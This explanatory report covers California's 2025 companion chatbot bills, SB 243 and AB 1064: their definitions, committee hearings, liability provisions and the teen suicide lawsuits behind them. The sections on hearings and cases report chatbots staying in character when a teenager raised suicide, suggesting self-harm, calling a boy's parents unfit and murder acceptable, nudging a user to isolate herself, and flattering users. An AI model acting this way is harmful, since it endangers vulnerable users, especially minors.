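# California's 2025 companion chatbot bills, SB 243 and AB 1064, and the Senate Judiciary Committee

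## What are companion chatbots, and what harm to teenagers did lawmakers hear about?

In 2025 the California Legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots, AI systems that people talk to as friends, romantic partners or confidants. SB 243, by State Senator Steve Padilla, set safety duties for companies that offer these chatbots in California. AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred certain chatbots for children. Both bills passed through the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 and vetoed AB 1064.

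The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), an analysis staff wrote for senators before the hearing, sets out the legal definition. Under SB 243 as the committee heard it, a companion chatbot is an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses. It must also be capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by showing human-like features and by sustaining a relationship across multiple conversations. The definition excludes bots that serve only for customer service. Those bots may write just as fluently, but people use them to complete a task, such as finding a parcel or cancelling an order, whereas they use a companion for the continuing conversation.

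AB 1064 had a slightly different test. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), it covered generative AI systems that their makers intend to meet a user's social needs, or that people will foreseeably use that way. The wording matters for general-purpose assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. They can hold a friendly conversation and remember details between sessions, so a test based on a system's capabilities may well cover them, whatever their makers intended.

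The two analyses mention Character.AI more often than any other service. Its users have made millions of bots, which they talk to by text or voice. Some of the bots imitate parents, girlfriends or therapists. Staff wrote that such chatbots, at their best, can improve a user's social skills, help with learning or ease loneliness. Staff also warned that simulated empathy may not help someone in a crisis, and that heavy use could disrupt a person's life.

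A California bill starts in the house where its author sits and has to clear both houses. Policy committees first judge its substance, the appropriations committee then judges its cost, and the full house votes. The second house repeats the sequence. According to CalMatters' *AB 1064* (2025), two Assembly policy committees heard that bill in April 2025, it reached the Assembly floor on 2 June, and the Senate Judiciary Committee took it up on 15 July. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the state Department of Justice estimated its own costs at about $500,000 or less. The bill came to the Senate floor on 10 September. Because senators had amended it, the Assembly then had to agree to their changes (concurrence) before the governor could sign or veto it. Both bills, as the Senate Judiciary Committee heard them, also contained a private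 right of action, which lets an injured person sue under a law instead of leaving enforcement to public officials.

### The cases of Sewell Setzer and J.F.

Staff used the same two cases in both analyses and took them from lawsuits and press reports. Both concern teenagers who used Character.AI.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, filed a wrongful-death suit that October. She alleged that for months he had grown isolated from his ordinary life while he held highly sexualised conversations with a chatbot named after a character in the television series *Game of Thrones*, and that he had openly discussed his suicidal thoughts with it. Staff reprinted part of an exchange from *The New York Times* in which the chatbot objects when he raises suicide. It responds in character, as someone who loves him and could not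 bear to lose him, and does not point him to anyone who could help.

J.F., a 17-year-old from Texas with autism, survived. *The Washington Post*, which staff quoted at length, reported that he had liked church and walks with his mother, but within six months he began to harm himself, lost 20 pounds and withdrew from his family. His mother found screenshots on his phone of his conversations with chatbots. One chatbot had brought up self-harm as a way to cope with sadness. When he complained that his parents limited his screen time, another replied that they did not deserve to have children, and one suggested that murder could be an acceptable response.

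Saved conversations are good evidence of what a chatbot wrote, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened without it. J.F.'s decline came in the same months as his use of the app, so the app may have harmed him, or he may have already been in trouble and turned to it. Setzer's case raises the same question, since he had struggled with his mental health, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Staff did not claim to have settled the matter, and wrote that Setzer's relationship with the chatbot "is being blamed for his suicide".

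### What witnesses told the hearings

The Senate Judiciary Committee heard SB 243 on 8 April 2025. According to the CalMatters transcript, the two witnesses who testified for the bill were Garcia, who had travelled from Florida, and Robbie Torney, senior director of AI programmes at Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group.

Garcia told senators that her son had explicitly said to several bots on the platform that he wanted to take his own life. No crisis-line message appeared and nobody alerted his parents. She said the character stayed in role and asked him whether he had a plan. She spoke again on 8 July, before an Assembly committee, and CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) contains her fuller account. She said there that the platform had "sexually groomed" her son for months, and that the chatbot had urged him to find a way to be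 with it and had never told him that it was not human. She added that Apple's and Google's app stores had both listed the app as safe for children aged 12 and over. She believed that he might still be alive if a law requiring suicide protocols had been in force.

She made two claims in her testimony that need different proof. The first, that the chatbot drew her son towards his death, requires evidence of cause. The second, that it did nothing useful when he told it he was suicidal, can be established from the saved conversations alone. SB 243's duty to refer suicidal users to crisis services addresses the second claim, and a legislator could support it without deciding whether the first is true. A ban on companion chatbots for children, as in AB 1064, depends more on the claim that the relationship itself does damage.

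Torney distinguished companions, which companies design to simulate relationships, from assistants such as ChatGPT. He said that when Common Sense Media tested companion products, the chatbots encouraged teenagers to drop out of school, run away from home or physically harm their parents. They also supported plans to bully a classmate online and to obtain drugs, alcohol or weapons, gave instructions for a sexual relationship with a much older adult, and reinforced delusions. Torney gave no figures for how often the dangerous replies occurred. Such tests show that a product can give these replies to a teenager, but not how many teenagers receive them or what those teenagers then do.

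Padilla also gave two examples. In 2021, a 10-year-old girl asked a chatbot for a challenge, and it suggested one that could have electrocuted her. In 2023, a chatbot advised researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to deceive her parents and go away with a 31-year-old man. Padilla did not say whether either product was a companion chatbot. Senator Akilah Weber Pierson, a physician, argued that a positive reply from a chatbot sets off a dopamine response that a child will want to repeat. Thomas Umberg, the committee's chair, described watching his daughter and granddaughter question a chatbot. It gave a sensible answer about how to be a better friend, but a question about loneliness led quickly to what he called "very dark spaces".

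The technology industry did not contest any of these accounts at the two hearings. Dylan Hoffman of TechNet, a trade association, told senators his group agreed that chatbots designed to imitate human relationships should have guardrails, and his colleague Robert Boykin said much the same to the Assembly committee in July. They objected instead to the bill's definitions and its private right of action.

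In a written statement to the committee on AB 1064, Bauer-Kahan argued that companion chatbots blur the line between real and unreal for a developing brain, and that they can foster deep attachments and stunt social and cognitive growth. She also referred to stories of chatbots encouraging disordered eating or suicide.

On 15 July, the day of that hearing, the same senators also heard from Javier Saini, a high-school student who founded the National AI Youth Council. His testimony, recorded in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2025), supported AB 410, a separate bill that would have required bots to disclose that they are bots. Saini said a friend had gone to a mental health website and believed she was writing to a trained counsellor. Over time the replies nudged her to pull away from other people and to doubt that anyone could understand her. She later discovered that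 she had been talking to a bot. The account is second-hand, and Saini did not name the site. It describes a harm that the Setzer and J.F. cases do not, because this user was deceived about whether she was talking to a person.

### What researchers had measured

The study lawmakers heard about most was by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, on chatbot use and loneliness. Padilla cited it at both SB 243 hearings. He said that people who used a chatbot more each day were also lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, and showed more problematic use. Ken Wang of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, who testified alongside Saini, reported the same correlation and specified that the heavy users were using ChatGPT.

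The correlation may mean that heavy use makes people lonelier, that lonely people use chatbots more, or both. In April Padilla used the word "correlated", but in July he told the Assembly committee that the evidence showed chatbots to be "a dangerous catalyst" for people who were already struggling, which a correlation alone can't establish. The study also looked at ChatGPT, an assistant, and Torney had just told senators that companions are a different kind of product. The results may hold for services built around relationships, perhaps more strongly, but that would have to be studied separately.

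The rest of the research in the committee's analyses is suggestive but not conclusive. Staff quoted an essay in *MIT Technology Review* by Robert Mahari and Pat Pataranutaporn, who had analysed a million ChatGPT interaction logs and found that sexual role-play was the second most popular use. They argued that a chatbot that reflects a user's wishes back could weaken the user's ability to deal with people who have wishes of their own. Staff also quoted OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o. During early tests, the company had seen users use language that suggested a bond with the model. OpenAI said these instances seemed harmless but called for research into longer-term effects.

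Some questioned whether the evidence was strong enough to act on. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, wrote to the committee that it was not clear that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify restricting all users, including adults. Legislative staff had milder doubts, writing in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) that AI systems might shape children's personalities in ways "that are not fully understood".

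Some advocates and legislators spoke with more confidence than this evidence supports. Josh Lowenthal, who chaired the Assembly's July hearing, said that youth suicide had risen 60% in a decade, "undoubtedly" because of technology. Most of that decade had passed before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so the figure is weak evidence about chatbots. After the Senate passed AB 1064, Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, stated that at least two teenagers had died by suicide "related to their use of AI for companionship". That wording doesn't claim that chatbots caused the deaths, but a reader could easily take it that way.

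### Adam Raine, and where the lawsuits stand

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high-school student in California who died by suicide in April 2025, filed the best-known case against OpenAI on 26 August. The committee had heard AB 1064 six weeks earlier, but both bills were still before the Legislature. The parents alleged that ChatGPT had advised their son about suicide (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). They sued for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. They also alleged that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use that ability for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). On the day of the suit, OpenAI published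 a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services.

In its reply to the court in November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's two main points, that Raine had told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If that count is right, it weakens the charge that ChatGPT ignored the danger. It also suggests a limit to laws like SB 243, because a chatbot can repeatedly urge a user to get help in a conversation that is otherwise harmful.

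Garcia's suit ended in a settlement, without a verdict on whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the federal court in Florida that they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims", according to a filing quoted in Axios' *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). The agreement covered Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and funded it. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or, for good cause, reopen the case. Character.AI had already barred users under 18 in October 2025.

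On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy joined the Raine suit with 11 other suits against OpenAI in a single coordinated proceeding and paused them all until a judge was in place to run it (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order re*, 2026). OpenAI had supported the move, which Adam's father, Matthew Raine, had opposed. By August Judge Ethan Schulman was running the proceeding, and he approved a team of lawyers to lead it for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

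More suits followed in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports four new private suits in San Francisco and separate suits by the attorneys general of eight states. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected the private suits to join the proceeding. The states cited the chatbot's flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI had set out to make users dependent.

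The families were still in court on 1 December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). The local outlet Focal News put the number of coordinated suits at 33 in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The families argue that it is a product, and that OpenAI made it defective by choosing to favour emotional intimacy over safety. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability.

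## What did the two bills propose, and how did the committee deal with them?

The Senate Judiciary Committee had 13 members in 2025. Thomas Umberg, a Democrat, chaired it, and Roger Niello, one of its two Republicans, was vice chair. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Welcome to the Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* lists privacy, consumer protection, the courts and the codes that govern civil lawsuits among the committee's subjects. During a debate on antitrust penalties in April 2025, Umberg told witnesses that his committee dealt with civil remedies and the Public Safety Committee with criminal ones. Both chatbot bills came to his committee because they regulated a consumer product and gave people a new right to sue.

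Each side may bring two main witnesses, who get two minutes each. Other speakers give only their name, organisation and position. Members then comment or ask questions, the bill's author makes a closing statement, and the committee assistant calls the roll. If some senators are away, the chair can put the bill "on call", which keeps the vote open until they return. The main witnesses have at most eight minutes in total, so senators get much of the detail from the staff analysis, which summarises the bill, quotes letters from both sides and may suggest changes.

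### SB 243 as introduced and as heard

Padilla introduced SB 243 on 30 January 2025 as a bill to protect minors. CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), which reproduces each version of the text, shows how much he changed before the hearing. The first version applied to platforms where users create their own chatbot characters. It would have required operators to keep chatbots from giving minors unpredictable rewards or pushing them to use the service more, and to warn minors and their parents that chatbots may not be suitable for some children. This version already required operators to remind users of every age periodically that the chatbot was not human. Operators would also have had to report each year how many times they had detected suicidal thoughts in minors, and how often those minors had gone on to attempt suicide or die by it.

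Padilla rewrote SB 243 twice in March. On 24 March he dropped the counts of suicide attempts and deaths, which a chatbot company would seldom know, and added a suicide protocol and a private right of action. On 28 March he added the definition of a companion chatbot and extended the duties to users of all ages. Operators could therefore comply without knowing a user's age, but the bill now also restricted what adults could receive.

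The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the staff analysis for the hearing on 8 April, lists the duties in that version. An operator, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California, had to:

- take reasonable steps to stop its chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions, and from encouraging people to use the service more or reply more often;
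- tell users at the start of every conversation, and at least every three hours while it continued, that the chatbot was artificially generated and not human;
- have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, including a referral to a crisis line, and publish its details online, before letting a chatbot talk to anyone;
- report each year to the State Department of Health Care Services how often it had detected suicidal thoughts in users, and how often a chatbot had raised the subject itself;
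- submit its platform to regular audits by a third party;
- disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

The rule on rewards addressed a familiar way of holding attention. A person who never knows which message will bring a reward has a reason to keep sending messages, and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics told the committee that digital products had long used such "variable reward" mechanisms. The bill did not define a reward, which in a conversation could be anything from an unlocked feature to a compliment. The rule against encouraging more use was also hard to apply, since an enjoyable conversation encourages more use even without manipulation.

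The annual reports would have distinguished cases where a user brought up suicide from cases where the chatbot did so unprompted, as one reportedly did with self-harm in J.F.'s case. But the figures would have depended on what each operator detected, so a company with poor detection would have reported low numbers and looked safer than a careful competitor.

Staff suggested that Padilla consider specifying an independent auditor, for a more objective assessment. They also suggested either giving the Department of Health Care Services guidance on what to do with the reports, which the bill lacked, or finding another recipient. They set out the free speech tests a court might apply to the bill's restrictions and disclosures, but did not predict the result.

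### The hearing on 8 April

Padilla told senators that children and other vulnerable people should not be "guinea pigs" for new products. He summarised the bill's requirements and called them common-sense guardrails. Garcia and Torney then testified for the bill, and Hoffman testified against it.

Before the witnesses began, Umberg thanked Padilla for a commitment to standard definitions and said that a lot of work remained. He had confused SB 243 with SB 420, Padilla's bill on automated decision systems, which was next on the agenda, and the two men immediately cleared up the mistake. CalMatters' transcript contains no commitment by Padilla to amend SB 243.

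Five senators besides Umberg commented, and none asked Padilla or his witnesses a question. Anna Caballero said she was appalled and did not understand "why we don't just ban the darn thing". She and Akilah Weber Pierson both said they were usually wary of private rights of action but would accept this one. María Elena Durazo argued that technology companies knew how to prevent such harm and should not have needed a law to make them do it. Henry Stern expected AI to enter most people's lives through loneliness rather than advances in health care or energy, and asked to become a co-author.

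Aisha Wahab, who had worked in technology, wanted a stricter bill. She said three hours was a very long time to talk to a chatbot and preferred a reminder every hour or hour and a half. She also wanted any mention of suicide or death to trigger a crisis message immediately, and said nobody was yet discussing how to tell whether a user was a child. No later version of the bill shortened the three-hour interval.

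The vote stood at 8 to 0 when Umberg put the bill on call. By the end of the day it was 12 to 0. Niello voted in favour, and Suzette Martinez Valladares, the other Republican, did not vote. The bill then went to the Senate Health Committee.

Padilla acted on both of the staff's suggestions. On 21 April he replaced the Department of Health Care Services with the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state's public health department, as the recipient of the reports, and required the office to post the data on its website. The Senate passed the bill 28 to 5, and on 3 July, while it was in the Assembly, he specified that auditors must be independent and that operators must publish a summary of the results. The final law kept the Office of Suicide Prevention's role, but amendments in September removed the audits.

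### AB 1064 before it reached the Senate

AB 1064 began as a much larger bill. When Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 20 February 2025, James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called it the most significant legislation ever introduced to protect young users of AI (Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan Introduces Groundbreaking Bill to Regulate AI Use for Children*, 2025).

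The version that an Assembly committee heard on 22 April would have created a regulator. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) describes a standards board of nine members, of whom the governor, the Senate and the Assembly would each appoint three. By 1 January 2028 the board had to adopt rules for sorting children's AI products into four levels of risk, by weighing the likelihood and severity of harm against the expected benefits:

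| Risk level | What belonged there | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm a child in certain ways, social scoring | Developers must take reasonable steps to keep children out |
| High | Systems that decide school admissions, watch for cheating in tests or target advertisements at children | Developers must assess the product before and after release |
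| Moderate | Products whose benefits reasonably outweigh the foreseeable harm | Registration, a label and audits |
| Low | Products with few foreseeable harms, if any | Registration, a label and audits |

Registration, labels and audits also applied at the two higher levels. The labels would have told parents about a product's purpose, data sources and risk level, and staff compared them to the nutrition labels on food. The scheme followed the European Union's AI Act, which also has four levels and bans the uses in the highest one.

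In May Bauer-Kahan accepted amendments in the Assembly Appropriations Committee that removed the board, the risk levels, the audits and the labels. Common Sense Media and Fairplay, another children's advocacy group, later told senators she did this because of the state's "current fiscal challenges". A board that writes regulations and keeps a public registry needs staff and money, whereas a ban leaves most of the work to companies and the courts. The Assembly passed the reduced bill by 59 to 12 on 2 June.

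The cut also changed the meaning of "covered product". In April the term included any AI system that children were highly likely to use, even a harmless one, because the board would sort the products afterwards. By July it included only the companion chatbots and other systems that the bill barred or restricted for children.

### What counted as a covered product in July

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), the staff analysis for the hearing on 15 July, gives three tests for chatbots. A companion chatbot was a covered product if it could foreseeably do any one of these things:

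- attempt to provide mental health therapy to a child;
- cause a child to develop a harmful ongoing emotional attachment to it;
- manipulate a child into harmful behaviour that results in "legally cognizable harms", meaning harms for which a court can give a remedy.

The therapy test did not require harm, so a chatbot met it if it could foreseeably attempt therapy, even if its advice was good. The attachment test depended on the word "harmful", which the analysis gives no way to measure. A teenager who talks to a chatbot every evening may be withdrawing from friends or may have no friends, and the studies lawmakers had heard about could not distinguish the two. The manipulation test was narrower than in April because it now required a harm that a court would recognise, rather than only harmful behaviour.

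Bauer-Kahan and Common Sense Media both described the bill more simply, as keeping companion chatbots away from children. The bill would still have allowed children to use a companion chatbot that could not foreseeably do any of the three things, but few developers could have been confident that theirs qualified. A chatbot generates a new reply each time, so it is hard to rule out that it will answer an unhappy child with something that looks like therapy.

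Four other uses of AI also made a system a covered product:

- collecting or processing a child's biometric information, such as a face scan, except to confirm the child's identity for access to a service, device or school, with a parent's consent;
- giving a child a social score, meaning a rating based on behaviour or personal characteristics that is likely to harm the child and is either out of proportion to the behaviour or unrelated to the setting the information came from;
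- assessing a child's emotional state, except in a medical setting with a parent's consent or in an emergency;
- scraping a picture of a child's face from the internet or surveillance footage without a parent's consent.

Most of these resemble uses that the EU's AI Act bans or restricts. Neither Bauer-Kahan nor her witness mentioned them at the Senate hearing.

The bill prohibited developers from making a covered product they intended for use by or on a child in California, and prohibited other companies and public bodies from using one that way. Developers and deployers of products not intended for children had to take reasonable steps to keep children from using them. The bill also protected employees who reported violations to the attorney general.

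### The hearing on 15 July

Niello opened the session that morning and estimated that the agenda had 75 bills. Umberg soon took over as chair and warned authors that he would strictly enforce the two-minute limit. AB 1064 was the last bill of the day. It came up in the evening, and CalMatters lists the discussion as lasting seven minutes.

Bauer-Kahan called AB 1064 a "fairly straightforward bill" after the changes in the Assembly. Her one witness, Torney, said that Common Sense Media would publish research the next day showing that AI companions were now mainstream among teenagers. In its statement on the vote, Common Sense Media (2025) said that three in four teenagers used them. Industry representatives from the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the Civil Justice Association of California opposed the bill.

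No senator asked a question about AB 1064. Just before, several had questioned Bauer-Kahan at length about another of her bills, AB 1018, asking about the cost of auditing automated decision systems and exemptions for aircraft makers. They may have been silent on AB 1064 because it was late, or because many of them had already discussed companion chatbots at the April hearing.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Committee Roll Calls* (2025) records a vote of 11 to 1 on AB 1064, with Niello against and Valladares not voting. Niello gave no reason. He had voted for SB 243 in April, and on the same day in July he voted for AB 410, the bot-disclosure bill. He may have been willing to accept duties on companies but not a ban. But AB 1064 also carried heavier penalties than SB 243, and those could have decided his vote instead.

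Bauer-Kahan had agreed to three amendments, which she remembered to accept aloud only after Torney had spoken. They responded to objections from industry:

- The rule on scraping would apply only if a developer knew that an image showed a child's face. The earlier wording had also covered a developer who reasonably should have known.
- Section 22757.22(a) and (b) would go. These provisions required consent before a developer could train a covered product on a child's personal information, or before a deployer could share such data for training. A child aged 13 to 15 could consent in person, and a parent had to consent for anyone younger.
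- A severability clause would keep the rest of the act in force if a court struck down part of it.

The knowledge standard mattered most for companies that download images in bulk. They rarely know whose face is in a picture, so the rule would have applied mainly to companies that deliberately collected children's faces. The amendments also deleted the consent rules, although Bauer-Kahan's statement in the analysis still promised that consent would be required before a child's data could train an AI model. The amendments did not change the three tests for chatbots.

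Staff also gave the First Amendment less attention than they had in April. They discussed it separately in their analysis of SB 243, but their analysis of AB 1064 only lists the right to free speech among existing laws. Yet AB 1064 was more restrictive, since it could bar anyone under 18 from a whole kind of conversation.

### Duties or a ban

SB 243 left companion chatbots available to everyone and regulated how companies ran them. An inspector could easily have checked compliance with much of the bill by opening the app to see whether the reminder appeared and looking for the suicide protocol on the company's website. But apart from the rule on rewards and engagement, the bill had few rules on what a chatbot could talk about.

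To address that gap, AB 1064 defined the prohibited product by what it might do to a child. Developers would have had to predict harm before it occurred, and could not have relied on a clean record if the danger was foreseeable. This would have given companies a reason to test their chatbots for unhealthy attachment and manipulation, which a rule about reminders would not. But companies would also have found it hard to know in advance whether a product was legal, and the cautious response would have been to exclude minors altogether.

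The two bills were compatible, and their supporters treated them that way. On 15 July, the day the Senate committee passed AB 1064, the Assembly Judiciary Committee passed SB 243 by 9 to 1, and CalMatters lists Bauer-Kahan among those who voted for it. If both bills had become law in the form the Senate committee heard, a companion chatbot that met one of AB 1064's tests could have stayed open to adults, with SB 243's reminders and crisis referrals. Its developer would have had to take reasonable steps to keep children out, which requires some way of telling them from adults. SB 243 alone did not require this, and Wahab had noticed that it was missing from the discussion in April.

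## Who could sue, and what did the bills' opponents object to?

Both bills let private people sue chatbot companies, but on different terms. The right to sue that Padilla added to SB 243 in March 2025 remained in the final law, published as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). AB 1064 included a private right of action from the start, but Bauer-Kahan changed it in the September version that went to the governor. AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces that version.

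| | SB 243, as heard and as enacted | AB 1064, July 2025 | AB 1064, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could sue | Anyone with an injury in fact | A child who suffered actual harm, or a parent or guardian for the child | Same as July |
| What had to cause the harm | A violation | Use of a covered product | A violation |
| Damages | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual and punitive damages | Same as July |
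| Other relief | Injunction, legal fees | Injunction, legal fees, anything else the court thought proper | Same as July |
| Public penalty | None | $25,000 per violation, sought by the attorney general | Same as July |

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Actual damages compensate for a proven loss, such as the cost of therapy. Punitive damages are an extra sum that punishes serious misconduct. The $1,000 in SB 243 is statutory damages, which a plaintiff can recover without proving a loss of that size.

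SB 243 gives any "person" the right to sue, so it covers adults as well as children. In July 2025, Assembly Judiciary Committee staff wrote that an injury in fact must be concrete, particular to the plaintiff, and either actual or imminent. Their examples were self-harm, a worsened mental health condition and a diagnosable psychological injury. They wrote that a user could not sue merely because a notice failed to appear.

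AB 1064 required "actual harm", which it did not define. Under the July version, the harm only had to come from using a covered product, whether or not the company had broken the law. If a 15-year-old had got past a developer's reasonable age checks and a chatbot had then harmed her, she could have sued even though the developer had complied with the bill. According to CalMatters, which records each version, the bill as introduced had required a violation, and the September text restored that requirement. From 2027, an operator would not have committed a violation if it had reasonably determined that a user was not a child, even if it was wrong.

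### Forty missed reminders

Suppose an operator knows a user is 15 but, because of a software fault, fails to show her 40 of the reminders SB 243 requires. The enacted law requires a reminder at least every three hours when a known minor continues a conversation, so she must have chatted for at least 120 hours. Suppose she also becomes depressed and her therapy costs $6,000.

SB 243 does not specify how to count violations. If a court counts each missed reminder, the statutory damages come to $40,000. If the missed reminders were spread over 20 conversations and the court counts conversations, they come to $20,000. If the court finds a single violation, they come to $1,000, and she would recover her $6,000 in actual damages instead. In each case she could also recover reasonable legal fees.

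However, she recovers nothing unless she proves that the missing reminders injured her. A court would ask whether she would have stopped chatting if a reminder had appeared, and whether stopping would have prevented the depression. Evidence that the chatbot's conversation harmed her would not be enough, because the injury has to result from a violation. A missed crisis referral would make a stronger case, and Assembly staff used it as their example of a valid claim.

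The same staff assumed that successful plaintiffs would usually claim actual damages, since anyone with a real injury would almost certainly have lost more than $1,000. That is probably true for one violation but may not be for 40, which would total $40,000 at $1,000 each.

AB 1064 did not require reminders, so these facts alone would not have breached it. If the chatbot had also encouraged the girl to harm herself, the September text would have allowed her or a parent to claim the $6,000 and punitive damages without limit. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 if making the chatbot available to her was one violation, or $500,000 if each of the 20 conversations counted separately. For a service with 10,000 child users in California, one violation per child would have meant penalties of up to $250 million.

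### Private suits or the attorney general

TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and their allies wanted a single public enforcer for SB 243, such as the attorney general. In a letter quoted by Assembly staff, they argued that private suits would expose companies to liability for trivial violations, such as a glitch that stopped a three-hour notice from appearing. They also said private suits were prone to abuse and encouraged confidential settlements. They argued that a single enforcer would be more consistent, could give companies guidance, and would produce judgments other companies could learn from.

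The injury-in-fact requirement addresses the glitch example well, but it addresses the worry about settlements less well. A company facing a doubtful claim still has to pay its own lawyers and may have to pay the plaintiff's too. If it can't predict how a court will count violations, settling may be cheaper than winning. Garcia's suit, brought under existing law, ended in a settlement, so it produced no verdict for other companies to learn from.

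The Civil Justice Association of California, a business group that campaigns against excessive litigation, objected that AB 1064 allowed private suits and punitive damages on top of public penalties. Private suits can compensate an injured child, which a penalty paid to the state does not do. But punitive damages and civil penalties both punish, and the bill had no rule for reducing one to account for the other. Bauer-Kahan could have met that part of the objection by dropping punitive damages and keeping the right to compensation.

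Private suits also cost the public money. The Senate's floor analysis of AB 1064 warned that the new right to sue could lead to cases that would not otherwise be filed, and estimated staff costs of about $10,500 for an eight-hour court day.

Supporters argued that families needed a remedy of their own. Common Sense Media said AB 1064 would give them "a clear pathway for redress", and Padilla wrote that SB 243 would make companies accountable for their products. The state's budget estimate also supports this argument. To enforce AB 1064, the Department of Justice expected to need one deputy attorney general, one legal secretary and $100,000 for expert consultants. A team that small could bring a few large cases against well-known companies but would have little time for individual families.

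Families could already sue for negligence or over a defective product. SB 243 preserves those claims and adds a right to sue that avoids some of their difficulties. A plaintiff suing under SB 243 can point to a duty in the statute instead of having to persuade the court what reasonable care required, as she would in a negligence case. She also does not have to show that a chatbot is a product rather than a service, which OpenAI disputes in the San Francisco cases. She still has to prove causation, the hardest part of most of these suits.

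### Did the definitions cover too much?

TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce also told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that SB 243 would burden general-purpose models, and that these models did not need to keep reminding users that they were AI. The bill's wording supports their claim about scope, since it defined companion chatbots by what a system could do and excluded only customer service bots. Assembly staff distinguished ChatGPT and Google's Gemini from companion chatbots, which companies explicitly design to form bonds with users, but the bill's definition did not mention design.

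The enacted law has more exclusions. It leaves out bots used only for purposes such as business operations, productivity or technical assistance, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response. ChatGPT probably fits none of these. It isn't used "only" for productivity, since the same person may use it to make a spreadsheet and to talk about a break-up.

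Whether this breadth is a defect depends on which chatbots are dangerous. The Raine family's suit is about ChatGPT, which a law limited to products sold as companions would not have covered. By September the breadth was deliberate, at least in AB 1064. The findings in that month's text cite the Raine case and state that companion features regularly appear in chatbots not intended to meet social needs.

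Bauer-Kahan's September definition was still narrower than her July one. It covered only chatbots that remembered earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asked emotional questions the user had not prompted, and sustained a dialogue about personal matters. A general assistant could do all three, but its maker could have avoided the law by removing one, for instance by stopping the assistant from asking unprompted questions about feelings.

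The industry coalition against AB 1064, which included the Computer and Communications Industry Association, called the bill's definitions vague and its knowledge standards unreasonable. Opponents also worried about the bill's effect on useful services. The Trevor Project, a crisis service for LGBTQ young people, came up as an example at the July hearing, so a support chatbot that such an organisation might offer is a good test of the wording.

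Under the July wording, a chatbot that treated every conversation as new would not have been a companion chatbot, because it could not sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. One that remembered a teenager from week to week probably would have been, and it would have become a covered product if it could foreseeably attempt therapy, even under a clinician's supervision. The objection was a good one in July, but the September text resolved much of it by allowing therapy under the direct supervision of a licensed or credentialed professional. An unsupervised chatbot that could foreseeably offer therapy would still have been off limits to children.

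Another part of the September text was harder to comply with. An operator could offer a companion chatbot to a child only if the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of any of six kinds of behaviour. One was prioritising validation of the user's beliefs or desires over factual accuracy or the child's safety. Language models tend to agree with their users, and although developers can reduce this tendency, few could promise that it would never appear.

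The coalition also argued that because companies collect text from the internet in bulk and cannot check each item, a court might find them reckless if some of their training data turned out to be a child's personal information. The July amendments removed the consent rules, and the September amendments removed the remaining restriction on training.

The coalition's members did not withdraw their opposition. On 8 September, three days after the last major amendments, the Senate's floor analysis listed the same six opponents as in July, including TechNet and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. The analysis also repeated their complaint about training data, which the amendments had resolved, so the list is weak evidence of what the opponents thought of the final text.

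### The First Amendment objections

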